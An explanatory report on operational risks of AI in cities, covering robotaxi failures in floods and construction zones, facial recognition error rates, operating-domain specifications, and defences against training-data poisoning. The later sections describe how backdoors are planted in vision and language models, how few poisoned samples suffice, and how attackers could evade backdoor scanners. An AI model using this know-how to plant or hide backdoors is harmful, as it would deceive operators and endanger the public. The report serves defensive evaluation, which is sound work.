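# Operational risks of fielding AI systems in dense urban environments

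## AI systems in cities and the three ways they fail

Artificial intelligence (AI) now drives taxis, searches crowds for wanted people, detects gunfire, times traffic lights and supports soldiers in cities. Nearly all of these systems use machine learning. Developers collect examples, such as street photographs in which someone has marked every pedestrian, and adjust a program until its output matches the marks. Engineers call the finished program a model. Operators then run it on streets its developers may never have recorded. Operational risk here is the chance that a system that passed its tests does harm in service or fails at the job people rely on it to do.

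The main kinds of system are these:

- Driverless taxis carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, went from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, across 15 markets, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026).
- Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. London's main police force describes it, on the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* page, as a real-time aid for locating people on a watchlist.
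- Gunshot detectors use microphones on roofs and poles to tell shots from other bangs and estimate where they came from. Weapon detectors scan people at entrances, or search camera images for guns and knives.
- AI traffic control adjusts signal timings to what cameras and road sensors record.
- Military sensing and decision-support systems merge many feeds to locate people or vehicles and propose actions to commanders. Anna Gielas, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, gives the example of a few motion-sensor triggers, some camera sightings of unfamiliar faces and a rise in local radio traffic, which software could combine into a single alarm about an unauthorised group.

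### Distribution shift, data poisoning and opacity

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train and test a system and the data it receives in use. For example, a car whose developers mostly recorded a freeway with every lane open might encounter the same freeway at night with cones across one lane. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model with no training data from below-freezing weather, which will not be accurate in those conditions. Other shifts develop slowly, as dirt builds up on a sensor or a landscape changes, and even an update to a sensor's software can cause one. Models still return an answer when an input lies outside anything in their training data, and the committee warns that they cannot reliably detect such inputs.

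Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training or retraining data to make a model misbehave. Someone with access to the training images for a bag scanner might label pictures of one type of knife as harmless, and the scanner would then let that knife through. In *Artificial Intelligence in Cities*, a report on terrorism for city authorities, Fricke and Townsend-Drake (2025) list similar possibilities, including a system that flags innocent people, misses known terrorists or misreads a licence plate. They present some of these as theoretical and concede that such an attack would take sophistication. They are more immediately worried that authorities often do not know what is in the training data and may find no forensic trace if somebody changes it.

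An AI system is opaque when operators, evaluators or the public cannot find out why it acted as it did. A man stopped by police after a face match may ask why the software picked him and get no answer from anyone present. The reason can be technical. Fricke and Townsend-Drake use the term "black box effect" for large language models (the kind behind chatbots) whose users know only the inputs and outputs. The reason can also be commercial, when a vendor keeps its methods secret, or organisational, when nobody kept the records needed to explain the system's action.

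Ordinary weather or roadworks will cause distribution shift, whereas data poisoning requires someone with a motive and a way into the data. Opacity differs from both because an opaque system may be right every time. When something does go wrong, opacity stops investigators from telling whether the cause was shift, an attack or an ordinary software bug.

Waymo's failures in November 2026 show how hard it can be for an outsider to identify the cause of a failure. On 5 November, three of its driverless cars drove into a freeway construction zone in California, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, Associated Press). The state regulator then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. One explanation is shift. The cars rely partly on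 high-definition maps made in advance, and *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (Infobae, 2026) notes that these maps no longer match a road that has suddenly changed. That explanation is plausible, and nothing in the reporting suggests tampering. But an outdated map, a vision model trained on too few examples of cones and a badly written driving rule could each put a car in the same closed lane. An outsider watching the video cannot tell these causes apart, and each needs a different repair. More street recordings would help a vision model that lacks examples but would not fix a bad driving rule, and they could make matters worse if somebody had poisoned them.

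### Poisoning and evasion

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's guide to the subject, classifies attacks by when they occur. Poisoning happens during training, when an attacker controls some of the training data, the labels, the model's internal parameters or the code. Evasion happens after deployment, when an attacker alters the model's input but not the model itself. People often use "poisoning" loosely for any attempt to fool an AI system.

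A stop sign can illustrate the difference between the three failures. Researchers have shown that small changes to a stop sign's appearance can make a classifier label it a speed limit sign. In this kind of attack, called evasion, the model was trained on correctly labelled data and will still read unaltered signs correctly. In poisoning, an attacker instead slips mislabelled photographs of stop signs into the training set, so the fault is in the model itself and is present at every junction where the model is used. Mud that gets on the sign by accident is a distribution shift.

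A backdoor attack combines poisoned training data with a later change to the input. An attacker might add mislabeled training pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticker, then put the same sticker on a real sign. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test-time data, though an attacker who controls the source code can also plant one. The model behaves normally until the sticker appears, so a good score on clean images is no evidence that a backdoor is absent.

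For an operator, the practical difference between evasion and poisoning is who could carry out the attack. Evasion in a city may require only paint or an odd pattern on a shirt. Poisoning requires access to the data supply, which may be hard to get for a closed military dataset and easy for one assembled from public images. Conventional attacks on a system's software and networks also remain a concern, and the National Academies committee judged that they often outweigh these newer threats.

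### What density changes

Density makes existing weaknesses show up more often and affect more people when they do.

Sight lines in cities are short, and buses, parked vans and pedestrians often block them. One of Waymo's November recalls followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The car would probably have done well in a trial with one officer standing in the open.

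A large fleet encounters rare events often. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) notes that Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week by June 2026. At that rate, a situation that arises once in a million miles would occur four times a week, whereas a person who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet it about once a century. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites regulator data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, so a fault in one ride out of 50,000 would occur roughly daily in that state alone. The rarest events, however, remain almost unstudied. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and something that happens once in 100 million miles would be expected fewer than three times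 in that record.

These calculations don't show that the fleet is more dangerous per mile than human drivers. Alvarez reports the company's own estimate that the fleet had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had on the same roads. Even if that figure is right, a fleet with an excellent average can still have a specific weakness that recurs every week, and the construction zones seem to be an example.

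Even a small error rate also produces many errors in a large crowd. London's police scanned 4.2 million faces in a year and made more than 1,100 arrests as a result, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. A system with a false alert rate of one in a thousand would have wrongly flagged about 4,200 people. The proportions were similar in a pilot in Croydon, south London, where more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 passers-by, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). When so few of the people scanned are being sought, even a low error rate can produce more false alerts than true ones.

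Streets change from week to week, sometimes faster than the people running a system can respond. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times from 1 October. Three of those entries came on 9 November, three days after the company had changed its operating domain (the places and conditions in which it claims the cars work) to reduce their exposure to closures, according to Infobae. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* also cites flooded streets, which led Waymo to pause service in Georgia and Texas, and the traffic around San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. Cities also differ in ways that no single test site covers. Gielas's Modern War Institute essay describes new sensor-equipped lampposts standing beside decades-old traffic lights on isolated controllers, with gaps between them where data drops out.

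Anyone on a pavement can move a cone or stick something on a sign, and if developers later retrain the model on camera recordings of the street, the altered scene becomes training data. The National Academies committee notes that attackers can manipulate data during retraining as well as initial training, including when operators retrain to keep up with a changed environment. Using fresh street data, the usual remedy for distribution shift, therefore also gives attackers a way to poison the model.

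Lastly, AI systems in a city can fail together because they share infrastructure and software. Waymo cars shut down in San Francisco during a power outage, according to CBS News. The company's recalls over closed lanes and police hand signals covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A human driver who misreads cones affects one car, but a software fault that causes the same mistake is present in every car, and the fleet is growing. Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report relayed by Reuters (Ramirez, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*).

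### Data sets, ground truth and what a test covers

Developers normally divide their examples into three parts. They fit the model to the training data. They use the validation data to compare versions and choose settings, such as how similar two faces must be before the software raises an alert. The test data stays out of both steps, and the score on it estimates how the model will do on new examples. (Confusingly, engineers also use "validation" for the broader job of checking that a finished product meets its users' needs.)

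A model's test score is a good estimate of its performance on new examples only if those examples resemble the test data. Suppose a team films one district for a month and splits the frames at random into training, validation and test sets. The test frames will show the same buildings, the same weather and often the same parked cars as the training frames. The model can then score very well even if it performs poorly two miles away. Setting aside whole districts and whole weeks for testing makes the test harder and gives a better estimate of how the model will perform in new places and at new times.

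Scoring a system also requires ground truth, an independent record of what actually happened. People supply it for stored photographs by labelling them, but it is much harder to get on the street. An officer can check a person who triggers a facial recognition alert, but nobody knows to check when a wanted person walks past without triggering one. British Transport Police immediately delete images of people who are not on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update. This protects privacy, but it also means that evaluators must plan any count of missed people before the trial starts. Police may not be gathering enough evidence even where they could. A UK inspectorate's report suggested that forces do not collect the data needed to judge facial recognition as an investigative tool, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

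The meaning of a test score also depends on whether the test covered one component or the whole system. A component test runs one part, usually the model, on stored examples. A system test runs the sensors, model, network, staff and procedures together under the conditions of use. The National Academies committee gives the example of an object detector inside a weapons platform's targeting system. The way engineers join the parts can add weaknesses that the detector does not have on its own, or remove ones that it does. The committee sees a use for both kinds of test, since data held back from training can expose some attacks on a model, while operational tests can uncover the effects of the environment.

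A facial recognition system can have a very low false alert rate and still contribute little to policing. In a deployment by British Transport Police, cameras stream faces to NEC's NeoFace M40 algorithm, which checks them against a watchlist. An officer then compares the images by eye and decides whether to approach. Between February and July, the force scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations, which cost over £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time. Biometric Update reports that the system raised one alert, which was false. That is a false alert rate of less than one in 500,000, but no arrest came directly from an alert.

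Police in Western Australia ran a trial of the same NEC algorithm and, in the first three months, scanned more than 900,000 faces, received 209 alerts and made 79 arrests. The two forces may have differed in their watchlists, alert settings, camera positions or crowds, and the published totals do not show which of these mattered. Even an accurate laboratory score for the algorithm could not have predicted both results.

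## Stating where the system may operate and what it must achieve

A test can refute an operator's claim about its system only if the operator specifies the conditions, the required behaviour and the number of failures allowed. Almost no failure would refute the claim "our taxis work in San Antonio". If a taxi drove into a flooded street, the operator could answer that floods are unusual and the taxis still work. The operator could instead claim that, in rain of up to 25 mm an hour and on streets with speed limits of up to 45 mph, its taxis will stop before any water deeper than 10 cm, with no failures in 300 approaches. A single failure in those approaches would then refute the claim.

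### How the standards describe an operating domain

Engineers usually call the operating domain the "operational design domain". The term comes from SAE J3016, a vehicle engineering standard that also defines the levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. A level 4 vehicle, such as a robotaxi, drives without a human backup but only inside its domain, while a level 5 vehicle would have no such limits.

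ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), gives developers a shared vocabulary and format for describing a domain. The vocabulary is a hierarchy with three branches. Scenery covers road types, junctions and temporary structures such as roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements include other road users and the vehicle's own speed. A developer works down each branch to something measurable, for example from "weather" to "rainfall" to a range in millimetres per hour.

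Much of this came from PAS 1883, a specification that the British standards body, BSI, published as *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). It withdrew that edition in March 2025, and BSI (2025) now offers PAS 1883 as a guide to applying the international standard, with more examples.

According to prostep ivip's *Fact Sheet*, one aim of ISO 34503 is to let operators and regulators cite a minimum set of domain attributes and performance requirements when they buy a system. However, the standard does not cover basic test procedures or the monitoring of domain conditions. A vendor could therefore describe its domain in the approved format without explaining how to check the description or detect that a car has left the domain, so the buyer has to ask for both explanations.

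These standards cover road vehicles, but defining an operating domain is useful for other systems too. The domain of a gunshot detector might specify building heights, traffic noise and whether the claimed performance applies on nights with fireworks.

### Why the domain is part of the claim

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) argues that people often treat monitoring records as if they were designed to compare systems. One of its examples is California's disengagement reports, in which companies testing self-driving cars gave their mileage and the number of times automated driving had to end. The companies chose their own routes and conditions, so a low disengagement rate could mean a good system or easy streets. Federal crash reports have a different weakness because they count crashes but not the miles driven.

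The paper argues that a result holds only for the users, places and conditions in which it was measured, and that extending it further takes more evidence. It calls the domain "part of the claim itself". The paper presents no new measurements and mainly concerns comparisons between systems, but its reasoning seems to apply equally to a single system's pass mark.

Under one proposed approach, evaluators match six things before drawing a conclusion: the capability they care about, the outcome they measured, the opportunities for that outcome to occur, the domain, the way the data arose and the comparison. For example, a fleet that has driven a million dry miles has had no opportunity to enter a flooded road, so those miles provide no evidence of how it handles floods. The useful denominator is the number of flooded lanes the cars have approached. The operator would have to record the approaches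 that ended well, because crash reports don't include them.

Listing a condition in the domain doesn't mean that the model can handle it. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a traffic sign reader built for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside its domain. A rare sign may be inside the domain, but the model may still fail to read it because the training set had too few pictures of it. The settings developers choose for training can also leave a model unable to read a particular sign. Safety guarantees no longer hold when a system leaves its domain, and the researchers warn that it is difficult to recognise when this happens in a complex environment.

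### Waymo's cars on flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo's recall filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), states that the car detected water it might be unable to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The flood swept the car into Salado Creek in San Antonio, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

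The car had detected the water, so the failure lay at least partly in how it responded. The filing describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on higher-speed roads. The filing gives no cause, but the software may have weighed the flood against the risk that a hard stop on a fast road would lead to a rear-end collision.

Testers would probably have found the defect if they had approached a flooded lane on a test track at 40 mph, but they might have missed it at parking speed. There had also been a warning in service when another empty Waymo became stranded in San Antonio floodwater earlier in April.

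Waymo narrowed the operating domain of all 3,791 affected vehicles on the day of the accident. It used weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places where higher-speed roads had a raised risk of flooding. The company described this as "limiting access to areas where flash flooding might occur" in a statement carried by Traffic Technology Today. The filing doesn't list the roads or give the rainfall limits, so an outsider cannot use it to check whether a particular street was open to the cars on a particular day. The permanent repair was still in development. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the remedy.

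The restrictions failed in Atlanta on 20 May. Streets flooded before the National Weather Service issued any warning and before Waymo's internal triggers took effect, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, told AJC (2026) that the Waymo she was riding in that day got stuck three times. It pulled into a flooded church parking lot, later drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and then stopped in water under a bridge after choosing the deeper of two lanes, while other cars were getting through in the shallower one. This is one passenger's account, but it suggests that the problem was wider than the recall described, because a church parking lot is not a higher-speed road.

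Waymo said that an empty car in Atlanta "encountered a flooded road and stopped" (Quartz, 2026). Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) described footage of a Waymo in Atlanta stopped in water almost up to its headlights. A car stopped there would meet a requirement to "stop for floodwater", so the requirement has to specify stopping before the water.

### A specification for wet streets

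The table lists conditions for a driverless taxi service in a city with occasional flash floods. All the figures are invented for illustration. A real operator would take the depth limit from the vehicle's manufacturer and the rainfall limit from its own tests.

| Condition | Inside the domain | Can the car tell for itself? | Required behaviour outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streets | Mapped streets with limits up to 45 mph, except listed underpasses and creek crossings | Yes, from its map | Plan no route there |
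| Light | Daylight, or night with working street lamps | Yes | Park at the next safe place |
| Rain | Up to 25 mm an hour | Partly; it cannot measure rain upstream | Accept no new rides; park on higher ground |
| Standing water | Up to 10 cm deep | No; it detects the surface but not the depth | Stop before the edge and turn back |
| Other road users | Ordinary traffic, including cyclists and buses | Partly; it may not recognise an emergency scene | Keep clear and call remote assistance |
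| Closures and flood warnings | None in force on the route | No; it depends on the city and the weather service | Leave the area within 10 minutes |
| Connection | Working link to remote assistance | Yes | Park clear of junctions |

The third column needs the most care. Wherever the answer is "no" or "partly", someone must name another source of information and state how late that information may arrive. Atlanta's official warning, for example, came too late to help. For standing water there may be no outside source, so the specification requires the car to treat an unknown depth as too deep.

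SAE J3016 uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable stop a vehicle makes when it cannot continue a trip. A stopped car can block other road users, and in a flood it isn't necessarily safe, because the water may rise. The specification therefore has to define where the car should stop as well as when.

The operator can then set pass marks, and should do so before seeing any results:

- In 300 approaches to water over the depth limit, at speeds up to 45 mph and by day and night, no wheel enters the water. A clean result would support a true failure rate below about 1% for approaches like those tested.
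- In 300 approaches to shallow puddles, the car makes no more than six needless stops. Without this mark, a car that refused to cross any puddle would pass.
- After at least 95% of its correct stops, the car is clear of junctions and crossings within two minutes.
- In an unannounced drill, staff learn of a flooded street and move every car out of the area within 10 minutes.

The drill tests the operator as well as the software, and the Atlanta service would probably have failed it.

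Each kind of error harms different people. A car that enters deep water endangers its passengers and their rescuers. A car that stops needlessly, or in the wrong place, holds up the people behind it, who might include an ambulance crew. During a storm in San Francisco on 18 November, one Waymo stopped in a flooded crosswalk and other cars had to drive around it, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). An operator that suspends service too readily loses revenue and strands people who had planned to ride home.

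The operator has less reason to care about a delayed bus than about its own passengers and revenue. It therefore makes sense for the city or its fire department to help set the limit on needless stops and the time allowed for clearing a junction.

### Narrowing the domain or improving the car

An operator can narrow a system's operating limits quickly. Waymo applied its restrictions to the whole fleet within a day, whereas a software fix for a rare hazard may take months to develop and test. Removing a street from the map is also dependable, because it doesn't rely on the car to assess conditions there.

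Weather limits are less dependable because somebody has to act on them in time. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* describes an earlier pause that followed an official flash flood warning, which is how such a limit should work. In the November storm, Waymo had tracked the weather for hours and reduced its fleet, but at least five cars were stranded on flooded streets, according to the mayor's count in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger waited half an hour at a flooded intersection before staff moved her car remotely. The following week, Waymo acted earlier, stopping its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, ahead of forecast storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

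Narrowing the operating domain also reduces the service. By 25 May Waymo had suspended operations in six cities, which left it with no operating domain there. A city can't count on a taxi company that closes for every storm, however safe it may be.

Improving the car would let it handle flooding that nobody forecast, but this is slower, and some of the old software's test results may not apply to the new version. Six months after the recall, Waymo's cars were still getting stuck in floods. It isn't clear from the reports how many had driven into water and how many had stopped because they detected it. Cars that drove in would need better flood avoidance, while those that stopped would need a better place to stop.

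An operator should usually restrict the car's operation first and expand it again when there is evidence that the car has improved. It should write down what evidence it will require when it imposes the restriction. During the November storm, Waymo's app told riders that service would resume "when road conditions improve and the forecast looks clear". That is a reasonable rule for reopening after a storm, but it depends only on the weather and doesn't require any test of the car's ability. California's regulator set a stricter condition when it barred Waymo from freeways over its cars' failures in construction zones. According to CBS News, the ban stays until the company demonstrates effective corrections.

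### What a list written in advance leaves out

When people list the causes of a hazard, they tend to list the ones they remember. A domain defined only by rainfall would let cars drive normally when a water main bursts on a dry day. AJC asked Waymo how its cars would respond to that kind of flood and got no answer. San Francisco was also preparing for king tides in November, and these can flood coastal streets without local rain. The specification above therefore has separate lines for rain and standing water. The rain limit gives early notice, and the water limit applies whatever the source.

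Conditions that are acceptable alone, such as drizzle, darkness and a blocked drain, may also be dangerous in combination. If testers divided each of the table's seven conditions into just four levels, they would have 16,384 combinations, and running 300 approaches in each would mean nearly five million approaches. Nobody will run that many, so testers have to choose the combinations that look most dangerous and accept that they will miss some.

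A specification also needs a default for anything it doesn't list. The cautious choice is to treat unlisted conditions as outside the domain. However, the car can only apply that rule if it detects that a condition is unlisted, which is the difficulty Hodge and colleagues describe. A very sensitive rule would also make cars stop and block traffic at every street fair and fallen branch. The operator can reduce the problem by revising the list after every surprise, including those in which nobody was hurt. Nobody was hurt in the first stranding in San Antonio, but a line about standing water added that week might have kept the second car out of the creek.

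## Checking training data and models for poisoning

A driverless taxi with a backdoor in its vision model could pass all 300 flood-approach tests in the specification above, because the backdoor would do nothing until its trigger came into view. An operator guarding against poisoning therefore has to check where the data and the model came from, as well as how the model scores.

### How poisoning works

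A guide from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev et al., 2025) sorts poisoning mainly by the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning makes a model worse at everything, until it is unusable. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning changes it whenever a trigger appears in the input. A separate category, model poisoning, covers attacks that alter the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) rather than its training data.

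The simplest way to poison a model is to mislabel its training examples. For example, a city might train a camera model to spot people waiting at a crossing, so that the signals can give them more time. Contractors mark the people in each picture. If one contractor deliberately leaves wheelchair users unmarked, the model may learn to ignore them. Ruining the whole model this way could require mislabelling a large share of the pictures, and the operator would probably notice the fall in ordinary test scores. The narrow error requires far fewer mislabelled pictures and is harder to detect. If one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, missing every wheelchair user lowers the model's score by only 0.2 percentage points.

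The trigger for a backdoor can be a small printed patch or an everyday object. NIST cites researchers who poisoned facial recognition systems so that wearing sunglasses or earrings caused errors. A police camera with such a backdoor would perform well in trials that didn't include the trigger, but anyone who knew the trigger could wear it to make the system fail.

Poisoned examples can also have correct labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker makes slight changes to the pictures and lets somebody else label them. A reviewer who sees a photograph of a stop sign labeled "stop sign" has no reason to object. These attacks typically require more poisoned examples, but NIST considers them realistic because the people who supply data often have no control over the labels. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malicious software, but antivirus programs label it.

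Some city systems keep learning from the public after release. Suppose the residents of a side street send a traffic app false crash reports to keep drivers away. The app might divert traffic that afternoon, but the effect of these false inputs ends when the reports stop. If the company also retrains its traffic model on the reports, they may poison it by teaching it that the street is blocked every weekday, and it may keep diverting drivers for months. Public map edits and networks of privately owned air or noise sensors have the same weakness, since an attacker can contribute to them without breaking into anything.

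NIST describes a similar problem in industrial plants. Sensor readings drift as equipment ages, so engineers retrain their attack detectors on recent data. An attacker who adds suitable false readings to that data can train the detector to treat a later attack as normal.

### How few examples an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested whether a larger training set dilutes the poison in language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other research groups, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to plant a backdoor, which was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

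The poisoning failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down, and the models poisoned with 250 or 500 documents all finished with rises above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

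The researchers also poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

These experiments used text, and the main one used a fairly crude backdoor, so 250 is not an estimate for a pedestrian detector. Image models learn from different data and might need more or fewer poisoned examples. The result still suggests that an operator shouldn't set its tolerance for suspect data as a percentage. A limit of 0.1% would allow 1,000 poisoned images in a set of a million.

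### Why random testing misses a backdoor

The National Academies committee treats poisoning as one form of what it calls AI corruption. The term covers any manipulation of data, hardware or software, deliberate or not, that makes a system give missing, inaccurate or misleading results, degrades its use, or exposes hidden information from its training. It includes both sabotage and heavy rain or fog that distorts a sensor's input. Tests on held-back data can easily miss a backdoor, and the committee judged that testing a model against all the possible triggers that might activate one is "intractable".

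Suppose that a trigger occurs by chance in one street image in a million, and that testers run 100,000 random images through the model. The probability that none of the images contains the trigger is 0.999999^100,000, or about 0.905, so the test has only about a 9.5% chance of including it at least once. The testers would need about three million images to raise that chance to 95%.

Even then they would probably overlook it. A model that is right 99% of the time makes about 30,000 mistakes on three million images, and the backdoor would add about three more.

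Testers could instead try out possible triggers, but there are too many to test them all. A patch of 10 by 10 squares, each black or white, can take 2<sup>100</sup> forms, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. A computer that tried a billion every second would need roughly 40 trillion years, and that would cover only black and white patches in one position. A close guess may not help either. Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled their triggers, and the poisoned models mostly behaved normally.

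A backdoor is easier to find if its trigger is common. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US research programme on backdoors, describes attacks triggered by an ordinary feature of a scene, such as a red car. On a city street, a red car would set off the backdoor every few minutes. An overall score might hide the resulting errors, but testers who broke down the model's errors by what else was in the picture would have a good chance of noticing the pattern.

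### Recording and signing the data

Tests on the finished model can miss a lot, so the checks should begin with the data. The operator needs a record of where each file came from, who labelled it and who has changed it since. When a batch arrives, software computes each file's fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. The supplier signs the list of fingerprints with a digital key. Before each training run, the operator computes the fingerprints again and rejects any file whose fingerprint doesn't match the list. The finished model gets a fingerprint too, so technicians can confirm that the model in a roadside cabinet is the version the evaluators tested.

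Signed records of where data and models came from let the operator detect changes made after the signature, including a swapped model file. If a labelling contractor later turns out to be dishonest, the operator can also use the records to find everything that contractor handled and retrain without it.

Signing does not reveal problems that existed before the supplier signed. Public image collections need particular care because some are lists of web addresses, and the picture at an address can change after someone has checked it. The operator should keep its own copies of the images. If a supplier withholds its training data, the operator can confirm only that it received the model the supplier meant to send.

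Signatures also protect against ordinary break-ins. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at the security firm Wiz found weak barriers between customers on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and gained access to private models. An intruder with that access could modify a model before its buyer downloaded it.

The test images need the same protection as the training images. The National Academies committee warns that an attacker who can manipulate the test data can stop evaluators from properly testing an important situation. It makes sense for a different team to hold the test set, under different passwords.

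### Auditing the labels

In a label audit, people who didn't do the original labelling relabel a random sample without seeing the first labels. The operator then looks for patterns in the disagreements by contractor, location and type of object. Deliberate errors are more likely than mistakes caused by fatigue to cluster around whatever the attacker wants the model to miss.

An audit sample may have to be larger than the operator expects. If 250 labels in a set of a million images are false, an audit of 1,000 images has about a 22% chance of including at least one of them. An audit of about 12,000 would raise that to 95%. If the set grows to ten million images and the attacker still needs only 250 false labels, the same 95% chance requires an audit of about 120,000. Auditors can improve their chances of finding false labels by sampling more heavily from new suppliers, and from scenes where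 an error would do the most harm, such as people standing close to the kerb.

Relabelling every image would miss a clean-label attack, because the labels are correct. Statistical filters can sometimes help. One kind compares the model's internal representations of images with the same label and flags outliers. Another adds each example to the training set and removes it if the model's accuracy falls. This suits availability poisoning but would probably miss most backdoor examples, since they barely affect accuracy on normal images.

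NIST's guide notes that filters work better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data, but a careful attacker would use as little as possible. Filters can also discard good data, such as a picture of a person on crutches in heavy snow, which is unusual but badly needed for training a city's pedestrian detector. Somebody should therefore look at the flagged images before deleting them.

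### Comparing with a model trained on trusted data

An operator can also train a second, usually smaller model on images that its own staff collected and labelled. The operator then runs both models on the same street footage, and people check the cases where the outputs differ.

Comparing the supplier's model with a trusted model is a good way to find targeted poisoning. If only the supplier's model misses wheelchairs, the two models' outputs will repeatedly differ on wheelchairs once enough of them have passed the cameras. The comparison should also reveal accidental gaps in the supplier's data, so it is useful even if there has been no attack.

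Comparing the supplier's model with a smaller one is a much weaker check against backdoors, because a dormant backdoor causes no disagreements and harmless disagreements are common. Suppose the supplier's model correctly answers "is anyone waiting?" for 99% of images and the smaller model does so for 97%. They will disagree on between 2,000 and 4,000 of every 100,000 images. A trigger that appears in one in a million images would add, on average, a tenth of an image to that total.

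The comparison can also fail if both models started from the same poisoned public model, because they might then agree even when the trigger is present. Developers often start from a public model and adjust it with their own examples, and NIST describes backdoors designed to survive this adjustment. To avoid this, the operator would have to train the trusted model from scratch, which takes much more data.

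### Scanning the model for backdoors

A backdoor scanner examines a finished model and estimates whether it contains a backdoor. Scanners don't need the supplier's training data, so they can be useful to a city that buys its models. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, set up the TrojAI programme to find out how well scanners could work. It announced the programme in 2019, started it in 2020 and published the final report in January 2026.

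NIST and other evaluators trained sets of models, some clean and some with backdoors. Research teams received labelled examples to develop their scanners, then submitted each scanner as a self-contained software package. NIST ran the packages on other models, using computers without internet access. It withheld these test models from the teams because the aim was an automatic tool, and researchers with access to the models might have solved the problem by hand. The first round, in 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered object detectors, malware detectors, programs that learn by trial and error, and language models.

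The programme settled on two methods. One is weight analysis, which checks a model's parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works best on smaller models, when the tester has similar models to compare against. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour by searching for a small change to the input that would push many different images towards the same wrong answer. If the search finds an unusually small change that does this reliably, it may have reconstructed a trigger. The software can calculate at each step which change would move the answer furthest, so it doesn't have to try all 10<sup>30</sup> patches. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew, though it takes much more computing.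 Some versions assume that the trigger always appears in the same place, so a more sophisticated attacker can evade them by varying its position.

In a language-model round in April 2024, the best scanners from four teams separated clean models from poisoned ones perfectly. Each scored 1.0, where the score is the probability that the scanner rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, and guessing scores 0.5. However, the evaluators had included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When they later tried the same four scanners on a set of 12 models with weaker backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was roughly as good as guessing.

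Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors lowered the typical scanner's score by less than 0.05. The later result is still worrying, because an attacker might accept a backdoor that works only some of the time if scanners are less likely to find it.

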